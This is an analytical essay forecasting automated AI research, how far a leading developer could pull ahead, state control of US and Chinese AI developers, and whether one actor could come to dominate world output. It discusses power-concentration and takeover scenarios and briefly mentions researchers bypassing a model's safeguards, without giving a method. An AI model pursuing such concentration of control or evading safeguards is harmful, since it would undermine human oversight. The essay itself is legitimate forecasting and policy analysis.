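OpenAI's date is a goal, not a forecast. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). By November OpenAI claimed "strong progress" towards it.

The AI Futures Project published a calculation in August that shows where its early dates come from. It starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's software engineers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and assumed that the part above 1 would double every five months. He expected engineers to become dispensable when uplift reached 20. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. An automated coder would therefore arrive around May 2028, or around November 2027 if the doubling time were 3.5 months.

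The calculation depends heavily on the first number, which is hard to measure. If uplift was already 4 in August 2026, as Anthropic's staff estimated in April, the five-month doubling time would give September 2027. Lifland's median moved by about three years mainly because of one report about one company, which suggests that the next report could move it a long way again. Zvi thinks the case for short timelines is sound but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

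### Developers' measurements of automation

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify it. The percentage does not measure how much faster the research goes.

Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have risen steeply. A group of its heaviest users put their coding uplift at 1.25x for a model released in September 2025, and a survey in April 2026 found an average of about 4x. In October, users of its most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

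Such estimates are poor evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with AI tools from early 2025 and found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use the tools. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks that result is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

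Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR made the most thorough measurement of research speed so far. Anthropic gave it access to staff, internal data and results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

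METR's main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

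Anthropic's own earlier published estimates were slightly lower. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the figures. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in the rest of the work, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),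 saying the details would help others go faster.

None of this amounts to a self-sustaining loop, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines as one that keeps accelerating progress even if compute and the number of human researchers stop growing. Anthropic's compute is growing rapidly, and its staff told METR that AI mostly assists people instead of contributing by itself. McCandlish, summarising METR's findings, wrote that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

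Some earlier evidence pointed to even less automation. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam saw no upward trend in the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks. But METR's report is newer and draws on unpublished data, and it describes signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. The report gives stronger evidence that AI is already speeding up research than that research will soon no longer need people.

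### How far ahead a lead of a few months would be

Suppose a developer automates its AI research and progress becomes *k* times as fast. If a follower reaches the same point *L* months later, the leader will by then have made *kL* months of progress at the old pace. For example, with a three-month lead and a fourfold speedup, the leader would be 12 old-pace months ahead when the follower automates.

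The calendar lag, however, is still three months. Once both developers work at four times the old pace, the follower can cover the 12 months' worth of progress in three months, but the leader will have advanced by the same amount in that time. The table compares this case with two others. In the middle column, each developer's speed doubles after every three months of automated research. In the last column, the follower works at only twice the old pace, perhaps because it has less compute.

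| Months since the leader automated | Both work at 4 times the old pace | Both accelerate from 4 to 8 to 16 times | Follower works at only twice the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 old-pace months ahead, 3-month lag | 12 ahead, 3-month lag | 12 ahead, 3-month lag |
| 6 | 12 ahead, 3-month lag | 24 ahead, 3-month lag | 18 ahead, 4.5-month lag |
| 9 | 12 ahead, 3-month lag | 48 ahead, 3-month lag | 24 ahead, 6-month lag |

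Acceleration alone widens the gap in ability between the leader and the follower, but it doesn't lengthen the time the follower takes to reach the leader's current level. That lag grows only if the follower moves more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. This could happen if the follower has fewer chips, if it can no longer copy the leader's public models, or if the leader or a government blocks it.

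In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027. Over those two months, the factor by which AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress rises from 10 to 25, so OpenBrain's lead equals 20 to 50 months of progress at the pace before AI sped up the research. DeepCent also has less compute, so its lag in calendar time would grow too.

At present speeds, the effect is modest. If AI made a developer's progress 1.8 times as fast, a two-month lead would equal 3.6 months of progress at the old pace. At 25 times the old pace, the same lead would equal more than four years of progress. In practice, the leader would speed up gradually, and its closest rivals would already be using AI assistants of their own. A rival working at twice the old pace would need only six weeks to make progress that once took three months, which would halve the time available to the leader.

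The calculation also assumes that there is always more progress to make. If better algorithms could provide only ten more years of progress at the old pace, a developer working 25 times as fast would reach that limit in about five months. A follower two months behind would reach it two months later and would then have caught up on algorithms, unless the leader had used those seven months to stop it.

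### Whether experiments and compute would limit the speed

A large AI workforce may speed up research much less than its size suggests, because researchers also need to run experiments. In AI 2027, Agent-3's copies do as much coding as 1.5 million top engineers, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. Dean expects that by the end of 2027 the leading developer will use about 35% of its compute for research experiments and only 5% to 10% to run the AI researchers.

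Anthropic's figures are consistent with a limit of this kind. If AI makes a fraction *a* of the research *m* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, and the steps must happen one after another, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − *a* + *a*/*m*) times as fast. If the staff are right that AI makes them 12 times as productive, but overall progress is only twice as fast, AI is speeding up about 55% of the process. Even infinitely fast AI could not make the whole process more than 2.2 times as fast unless it also took over some of the other 45%.

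The staff's estimate is probably too high. If so, AI is speeding up a larger share of the work by a smaller factor. If *m* were 4, the share would be two thirds, and progress could reach at most three times the old pace. Either way, for progress to be four times as fast, AI must speed up more than three quarters of the process.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related argument by separating AI's efficiency, meaning how much research it produces with a given amount of compute, from its capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do eventually limit the pace of research. Improving capability removes this limit, so a developer's research could speed up abruptly once its AI learned the last few tasks.

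The AI 2027 team doubts that a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that better researchers get more out of the same chips, and that about half of the gains since 2020 came from better algorithms. The second point shows that algorithms matter, but it is weaker evidence about what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of chips, because compute for experiments was also growing quickly in those years.

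METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

### Whether progress would keep accelerating

A self-sustaining acceleration depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips and its AI does all the research. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. Progress accelerates if each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the last, because each then takes less time, and slows down if each requires more than twice as much.

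For example, suppose the first doubling takes six months and each one requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The second takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4. If each requires 2.5 times as much, the second takes 7.5 months and the third about 9.4. A fairly small difference in how quickly research gets harder therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Forecasters have no direct observations of fully automated research to help them estimate that difficulty.

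In the accelerating example, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, so, taken literally, an infinite number of doublings would occur within 24 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that such growth would require the time between one AI and the better AI it helps to create to fall rapidly towards zero. If training and testing each new model always takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 rounds of improvement a year, however clever the researchers are.

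Even twelve rounds in a year would multiply the software's efficiency about 4,000 times if each round doubled it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI able to replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months, which doesn't require unlimited growth.

The time each cycle of AI improvement takes already affects forecasts. In its August update, the AI Futures Project began to model the training runs that developers need before they can benefit from better software, which made very fast acceleration less likely in its model. One of its forecasters also gave a 25% chance that hidden delays would make the step from automated coding to expert-level AI take at least six months. The cycles may be getting shorter, though. METR found that Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models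 between July and October 2026.

### How soon rivals would follow

The leading American developers have been close in capability for at least a year. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less than two months apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026. If that gap lasts until AI research is fully automated, the first developer to automate it will lead by weeks, or a couple of months at most.

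Several developers also appear to be accelerating at the same time. The Random Archivist reports in *2027*, a personal newsletter, that OpenAI has rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement. The Random Archivist also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects AI to help Google train and release models faster over the next 12 months. Companies have reasons to boast about such progress, and neither claim is a measurement like METR's.

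METR studied only Anthropic, so its report does not show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers. If Anthropic had worked at 1.9 times its old pace for a year while an equally good rival stayed at the old pace, Anthropic would have gained a lead of about 11 months of work at that pace. Public models show no such gap. The best public score rose by 16 points between August 2025 and September 2026, almost exactly the previous year's rate.

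The unreleased models make this evidence less reassuring. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos, but the newer internal models rule that out. OpenAI and Google may have similar models, in which case the race is as close as it looks. Otherwise, Anthropic could have a lead that rivals will discover only when it releases those models or uses them to build better ones.

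Developers with similar general scores could also automate AI research at different times. Full automation depends on the last tasks that still need people, and research taste may be one of them. A developer whose models write excellent code but choose poor experiments could reach full automation months later than a rival with the same overall score. The lead in automation could therefore be longer than the lead on public indexes, and a different company might hold it.

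Chinese developers would probably automate AI research later than American ones. Most estimates put China's best models four to eight months behind, and its developers have much less compute for experiments. If automation made an American developer four times faster and a Chinese developer automated four to eight months later, the American developer would by then be ahead by 16 to 32 months of progress at the old pace. Theft could remove much of that gap, as it does in the scenario AI 2027.

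On present evidence, one developer is quite likely to fully automate AI research a few weeks before any other, but unlikely to stay alone for a year. Staying alone longer would require a hidden lead, a large advantage in compute or some way to stop competitors. Comparable measurements from several developers would help to rule out a hidden lead. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and asked others to do the same. If METR found that OpenAI and Google had also doubled their pace of progress, sole possession would look less likely. If they had not, Anthropic's lead would be growing each month by nearly a month of progress at the old pace.

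## A government taking control of its country's AI developers

A company has few ways to stop its rivals from catching up, but a government could stop them by taking control of every developer in its country. If the US government did this, it would immediately control most of the world's AI compute and all of the leading models, with Chinese developers four to eight months behind. No government has done this yet. During 2026, the US government gained the practical power to delay models, choose who could use them and take one off the market, but it could not tell a company what to build.

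### Degrees of state control

State control of AI developers ranges from ordinary contracts to outright ownership.

| Degree | What the government can do | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and procurement | Set terms for what it buys, or refuse to buy | What to build, and whether to accept the terms |
| Licensing | Block or delay a model | What to build and what to use it for, within the licence |
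| Compelled priority access | Make the company fill government orders first | How to run its research and use its remaining capacity |
| Merged national project | Pool the developers' staff, chips and models, and direct the work | Very little, though investors may still own the companies |
| Nationalisation | Own the developers and appoint their managers | Only what the government delegates |

A government becomes a single actor when it can direct the developers' work even if their executives object. Contracts don't give it that power, because a company can turn them down. Licensing lets it keep a model off the market, but not force a company to build one. Priority access gives it more power than either. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, American presidents have made manufacturers fill government orders before anyone else's. A president who used the law on AI developers might get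 first use of their models and data centres, while the companies kept running their own research.

The government would clearly become a single actor only through nationalisation or a merged project in which officials could overrule the companies. If executives and officials each had a veto, the project would still need everyone's consent.

A government can own part of a company without controlling it. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for golden shares, which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at risk. Such a share would work much like a licence. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) criticises American conservatives for giving the federal government stakes in private companies, but a minority stake does not let a government direct a company's research.

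A government could come close to command by combining weaker powers. If it could keep the best models from everyone else and guarantee its own use of them, it would be the only user of the most powerful AI. A private company would still run that AI and could refuse particular tasks, as Anthropic has. Mondaq's *License To Model*, a legal analysis from July 2026, argues that the US government wants unrestricted use of AI for itself while limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models.

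### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of state control. In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the mental work people do. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies or be trusted with its military uses. He expected the leading researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity.

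Aschenbrenner thought the companies might join the government's effort more or less voluntarily, through defence contracts or a joint venture, so the government would not literally have to nationalise them. Their relationship with the government might end up like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon. His forecast could therefore come true without the government and the companies becoming a single actor, since a defence contractor keeps its own management and can decline work.

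Security fears led the government to get involved in 2026, as he predicted, but the rest of his forecast has not come true so far. Private investors are paying for the data centres, the researchers still work for competing companies, and the Pentagon has spent most of the year trying to remove one of the leading developers from its supply chain. His forecast runs until the end of 2028, but the government would have to reverse the Pentagon's policy to create a merged project.

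### Government intervention in AI 2027

In the AI 2027 scenario, China is the first country to centralise AI development. Its leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and the country's best researchers gradually join a collective led by DeepCent. The government sends more than 80% of new chips to a site beside the Tianwan nuclear power station.

The US government moves more slowly. After the theft of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The president considers taking the company over, but puts the decision off after technology executives warn that this would ruin a successful business. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, he uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the trailing American companies' compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%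 within weeks, whereas a developer whose compute grew 33% faster than the world's would need until about 2030 to reach that share.

As of August 2026, China had not kept to this schedule. The American government has intervened earlier than in the story, but it set out to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, whereas the fictional White House draws closer to the leading developer. It also restricted models because it feared their users would carry out cyberattacks, not in response to a theft.

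### The Centre for Future Generations scenarios

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios with two endings each. It sorts them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or spread among several. CFG finished them in April 2025 and describes them as "not predictive".

CFG built the scenarios from nine true-or-false conditions, which give 512 combinations. It discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. CFG counts a company, government project or international consortium as a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors. It counts US–China rivalry as escalating if both governments have started large projects to outpace each other. These projects could involve nationalisation,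 investments of more than $10 billion or far-reaching partnerships with companies, so the rivalry can escalate in CFG's sense without either government taking control of its country's AI developers.

CFG assumes that such a race would not begin until AI agents could at least triple the speed of the whole AI research process, because governments would not treat AI as a security priority before then. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 implied that AI was making the company's progress a little less than twice as fast, but the US government had already intervened by then because of models' hacking abilities. CFG could still be right that large state projects will come later, but its reason for expecting a delay now looks weak.

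In Big AI, one of CFG's scenarios, power moves from governments to companies. Crises over faked videos lead the United States towards restricting open-weight models, investors demand closed systems, and a few companies come to dominate. In one ending, the companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. Events in 2026 suggest the leading companies are still far from that position.

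### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified US government networks, and it held a $200 million contract with the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic would not agree, War Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared on 3 March 2026 that Claude posed a supply chain risk. The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

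The government made the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California set one aside because the law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

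On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her warning that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a threat to national security.

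The designation punished Anthropic without putting the government in charge of it. The department justified the ban partly by saying it lacked such control and feared that a defence system built on Claude might fail to respond when needed. Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost the contract, which was worth less than 1% of the $30 billion in annualised revenue it had reached by the end of March, though the ban on contractors may have cost it more.

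In a court filing in October, 17 former national security officials warned that the ruling, if it stands, would let any administration punish a company that had fallen out of favour (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

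### Control over the release of models

The government has been better at blocking models than at changing how they behave. In the spring, Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to its Mythos model. The White House said no and Anthropic complied, though it was unclear whether the White House could legally insist, according to Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*.

In June the government took a released model off the market. On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to design a system for companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for review before release. On 12 June, after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's new Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic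 may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 after 19 days. To get the controls lifted, it agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The government's power to block one model thus gave it some influence over later ones. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that companies now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. But the export order worked so well partly because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. A developer that checked its users' nationality could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans.

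In July officials also began deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to a CNBC report republished in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The rules were still secret in October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that even which models they covered was unclear.

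### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that President Trump called morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* lists its four main commitments: internal controls that track what models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. The accord gives the government information about the companies and influence over them, but not control of them, because they still choose their own staff and research.

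President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play. Its charter also includes improving responses to AI incidents, but under existing government powers.

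By mid-October the Force was nevertheless telling the companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Michael has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that no published rule defines cooperation, so a company that signs a voluntary agreement may be acting under threat.

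Accounts of the latest deadlines differ on who set them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Force gave developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. According to the White House, as reported by iDNES.cz, the companies promised to do this by the end of the year and want the oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027. A missed deadline would be better evidence of how much power the Force has than either account is.

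### State direction in China

The Chinese government has more tools for directing companies than the American government does, and it faces less resistance from courts. Since 2023, developers have had to register chatbots with regulators before offering them to the public. A state-backed investor also owns 1% of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, one of the country's largest AI developers, and the stake comes with a board seat. Some people now propose similar stakes, known as golden shares, in American companies.

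Chinese companies that were badly short of compute held back from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after guidance from the Chinese government, the clearest recent example of state direction in China. American developers have accepted limits on who may use their models, but the US government has not persuaded any of them to go without chips they need.

Even so, Chinese developers compete on price, raise money from private investors and publish rival models. If Beijing merged them, it would control at most about a tenth of the world's AI compute. China could become a single actor more easily than the United States, but it would be much further from most of the thresholds.

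### Why governments may take command

A government can use force that no company can match. The Fable 5 order showed how quickly this advantage can take effect when a leading developer shut down its best public model within hours, without waiting for a court. Officials willing to issue such an order over a flaw in a model's safeguards would probably go much further if they thought a model could disable an army or a power grid.

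Governments' reasons for acting are also getting stronger. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but the National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades. A government that depends on secret communications can't easily let a private company decide how to handle such discoveries, and it may want to use them against other countries first.

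Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for more government power over AI. According to an Axios article republished in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in an essay that the government should be able to block the training or release of AI models. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become. Both proposals amount to licensing, and neither company offered to let officials run its research. Some writers on the left want to go further. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own.

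Three bills in Congress would put the power to block dangerous models into law. The most ambitious, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research, in which case no company could lawfully automate its research fully on its own. Most of the bill, however, would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, the limits would begin around the end of 2028, but the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

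### Why control may stay divided

A government can switch off a model without understanding it, but it needs skilled researchers to build the next one. Those researchers work for private companies, and they could resign or work more slowly if soldiers or officials took over. The Fable 5 order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models, and a government project with strict security rules might have to exclude such people permanently.

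American law also makes a takeover hard. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The government would have to compensate the owners of any company it nationalised. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't remove these obstacles, because it concerns what the government may refuse to buy.

The present administration also doesn't seem to want control of AI developers. President Trump has opposed strict regulation, saying it would help China. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan an attempt by large companies to impose costs that start-ups couldn't afford. Government departments have also pursued conflicting policies. The Commerce Department had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release while the Pentagon was treating the company as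 a security risk. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which will make it harder for the president to obtain new powers and easier for Congress to investigate how he uses existing ones.

Allied governments have some influence too. The European Union pressed Anthropic to give important European companies access to Mythos, but the White House refused. Europe has more leverage through the Dutch company ASML, which has a monopoly on the machines that print advanced chips. An embargo on those machines would take years to reduce the amount of compute in the United States, so it would be more useful against a slow takeover than a sudden one.

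A licensing law is therefore considerably more likely than a merged national project by the end of 2028. Licensing has support from companies and in Congress, and the government already does something similar without a law. A merged project would probably require a shock, such as a devastating cyberattack, a war over Taiwan or evidence that China was about to take the lead. Executives might then agree to measures they would now fight in court.

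### Signs of a real transfer of command

Audits, embedded evaluators and voluntary accords would tell the government more about what developers are doing without putting it in charge. Stronger evidence would be:

- a developer training a model, or removing its restrictions, on government orders that it had publicly opposed;
- officials choosing a developer's research leaders or deciding how it divides its compute;
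- competing developers pooling their chips and unreleased models at the government's direction;
- the government holding a copy of the best model's weights, with enough staff and chips to run and improve it without the company;
- the government ignoring a court ruling in a developer's favour.

The Anthropic case could soon provide evidence of the first kind. If the company loses its appeal and then accepts the Pentagon's terms, the government will have forced a leading developer to change what its models will do. If the company loses but keeps its restrictions, the government's power will still be mainly to exclude.

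The Super Intelligence Force should finish its report around February 2027. If it recommends licensing models, that would formalise existing practice. If it recommends using the Defense Production Act on data centres, or bringing the developers into one project, that would be the first official step towards the kind of government control that Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 describe.

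## Half of world output, and independence from human cooperation

No company or government is close to producing half of the world's output, or to managing without people's cooperation. The United States, the largest economy, produces about a quarter of world output, while the leading AI developers each produce less than 0.1%. Forecasters usually expect these two thresholds to be reached after the others, if at all, because both depend on factories, power stations and robots, which take years to build. An actor would probably also need to automate AI research first, to design machines that could replace manual labor.

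### The argument that one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson makes the case, which he describes as speculative, in the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world. His argument has four premises: growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the leading country starts with more than half of world output, it limits the spread of its technology, and it does not give away too much of the gain when it trades.

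At present, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If output starts at *Y₀*, it reaches *Y₀*/(1 − *kY₀t*) after *t* years, where *k* is the constant of proportionality.

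Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output and initially grows at 6% a year, while the rest of the world produces 40% and initially grows at 4%. If each side's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, and the two don't trade or copy each other, the leader has 69% after ten years and 86% after 15. The formula makes the leader's output infinite in the 17th year, so it can only describe a limited period.

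The leader's size relative to its rival can increase even if its lead in years stays the same. An economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3% a year. If both later double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as its rival.

Trade is the reason for the second premise. The United States has only a quarter of world output and would have to pass half first, because otherwise the other countries could outgrow it by trading with each other.

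Davidson thinks a country with a technological lead could plausibly come to produce most of the world's output, and compares this with Britain, whose share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would produce a little over 70% of the world total. The same rise would give China two thirds. But Britain took four centuries, and going from 1% to 8% is much easier than going from 25% to 70%. The comparison shows that a technological lead can greatly change a country's share, but gives little reason to expect a majority by the early 2030s.

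The United States and its allies already produce just over half of world output. Davidson considers such a bloc more likely than a single country to try to outgrow the rest of the world, perhaps by extending today's export controls. The bloc would be a single actor only if one government could direct all the others.

### Objections and Davidson's replies

No country can make everything it needs. If trade ended suddenly, the United States would have to recreate the work of foreign chip suppliers and many others. Davidson replies that if every country's output temporarily fell by two thirds, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could use that position to demand better terms of trade, or withdraw from trade gradually. An economy that doubles every year would also soon make up even a large loss.

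He finds the spread of technology a more serious problem. The leader has to discover new methods, but others can copy them, as China and Japan did when they grew faster than the United States in the 20th century. Secrecy may not help much. Davidson thinks that OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model trained to reason at length, made similar systems much easier to build, even though OpenAI did not publish its methods.

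The gains from trade would also spread to other countries. AI can supply mental work, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build better robots. If several American companies compete to sell this advice, the Germans may keep most of the profit, but a single American seller could charge far more. Either way, the first robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

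The size of this problem depends on whether other countries have good AI of their own. If they do, they can copy a new machine almost as fast as the leader can invent one, but if they have only human engineers, the machine may be obsolete before they understand it. It looks more likely that they will have good AI, because Chinese and open-weight models trail the leading models by only a short time.

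Davidson also considers whether members of a bloc would fear being outgrown next. If 51 out of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

He leaves military force out of the argument, which is a large omission. The American economy is already many times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dictating to it. A country with 70% of world output might eventually develop a defence against nuclear attack, but output alone would not provide one.

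Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

### Resources in space

A country could also reach half of world output by capturing energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more than everyone else combined.

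A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of these resources, which would leave its share unchanged. Davidson thinks its share would grow only if being first let it claim more than 60%. Even a proportional claim could make a temporary lead permanent. Other countries would eventually catch up with a country that had 90% of world output, because it would run out of new technology to discover, but they could not do so if it already held 90% of the solar system's energy. This affects how long dominance might last, but hardly matters for forecasts to the early 2030s.

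### Whether one company could outgrow the world

In an appendix, Davidson calls it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating AI research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's compute. It would then have to build more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else owns.

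The world's stock of such capital is worth about $400 trillion. Davidson supposes that the company buys $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. To match the world's stock in that time, the company's capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He estimated that capital would double about once a year soon after AI could match human workers. At that rate the company would need nearly nine years. Even if its capital doubled every three months, it would need more than two years.

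Davidson later decided that he should have assumed the more powerful AI that would exist at the end of a period of very fast software progress, which made monthly doubling more plausible than he had thought. A company would also find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its competitors. But its government would see it gaining enormous industrial power, which could be converted into military power, and would have strong reason to step in, as the US government did in 2026 when it took a model off the market over a much smaller concern.

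### From $70 billion of revenue to half of world output

The revenue of AI developers is growing so fast that a simple extrapolation reaches half of world output surprisingly soon. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in both September and November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A September report by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, which cited unnamed sources saying the figure was nearing $70 billion, therefore appears too high. Anthropic's revenue is closer to $70 billion. It was about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

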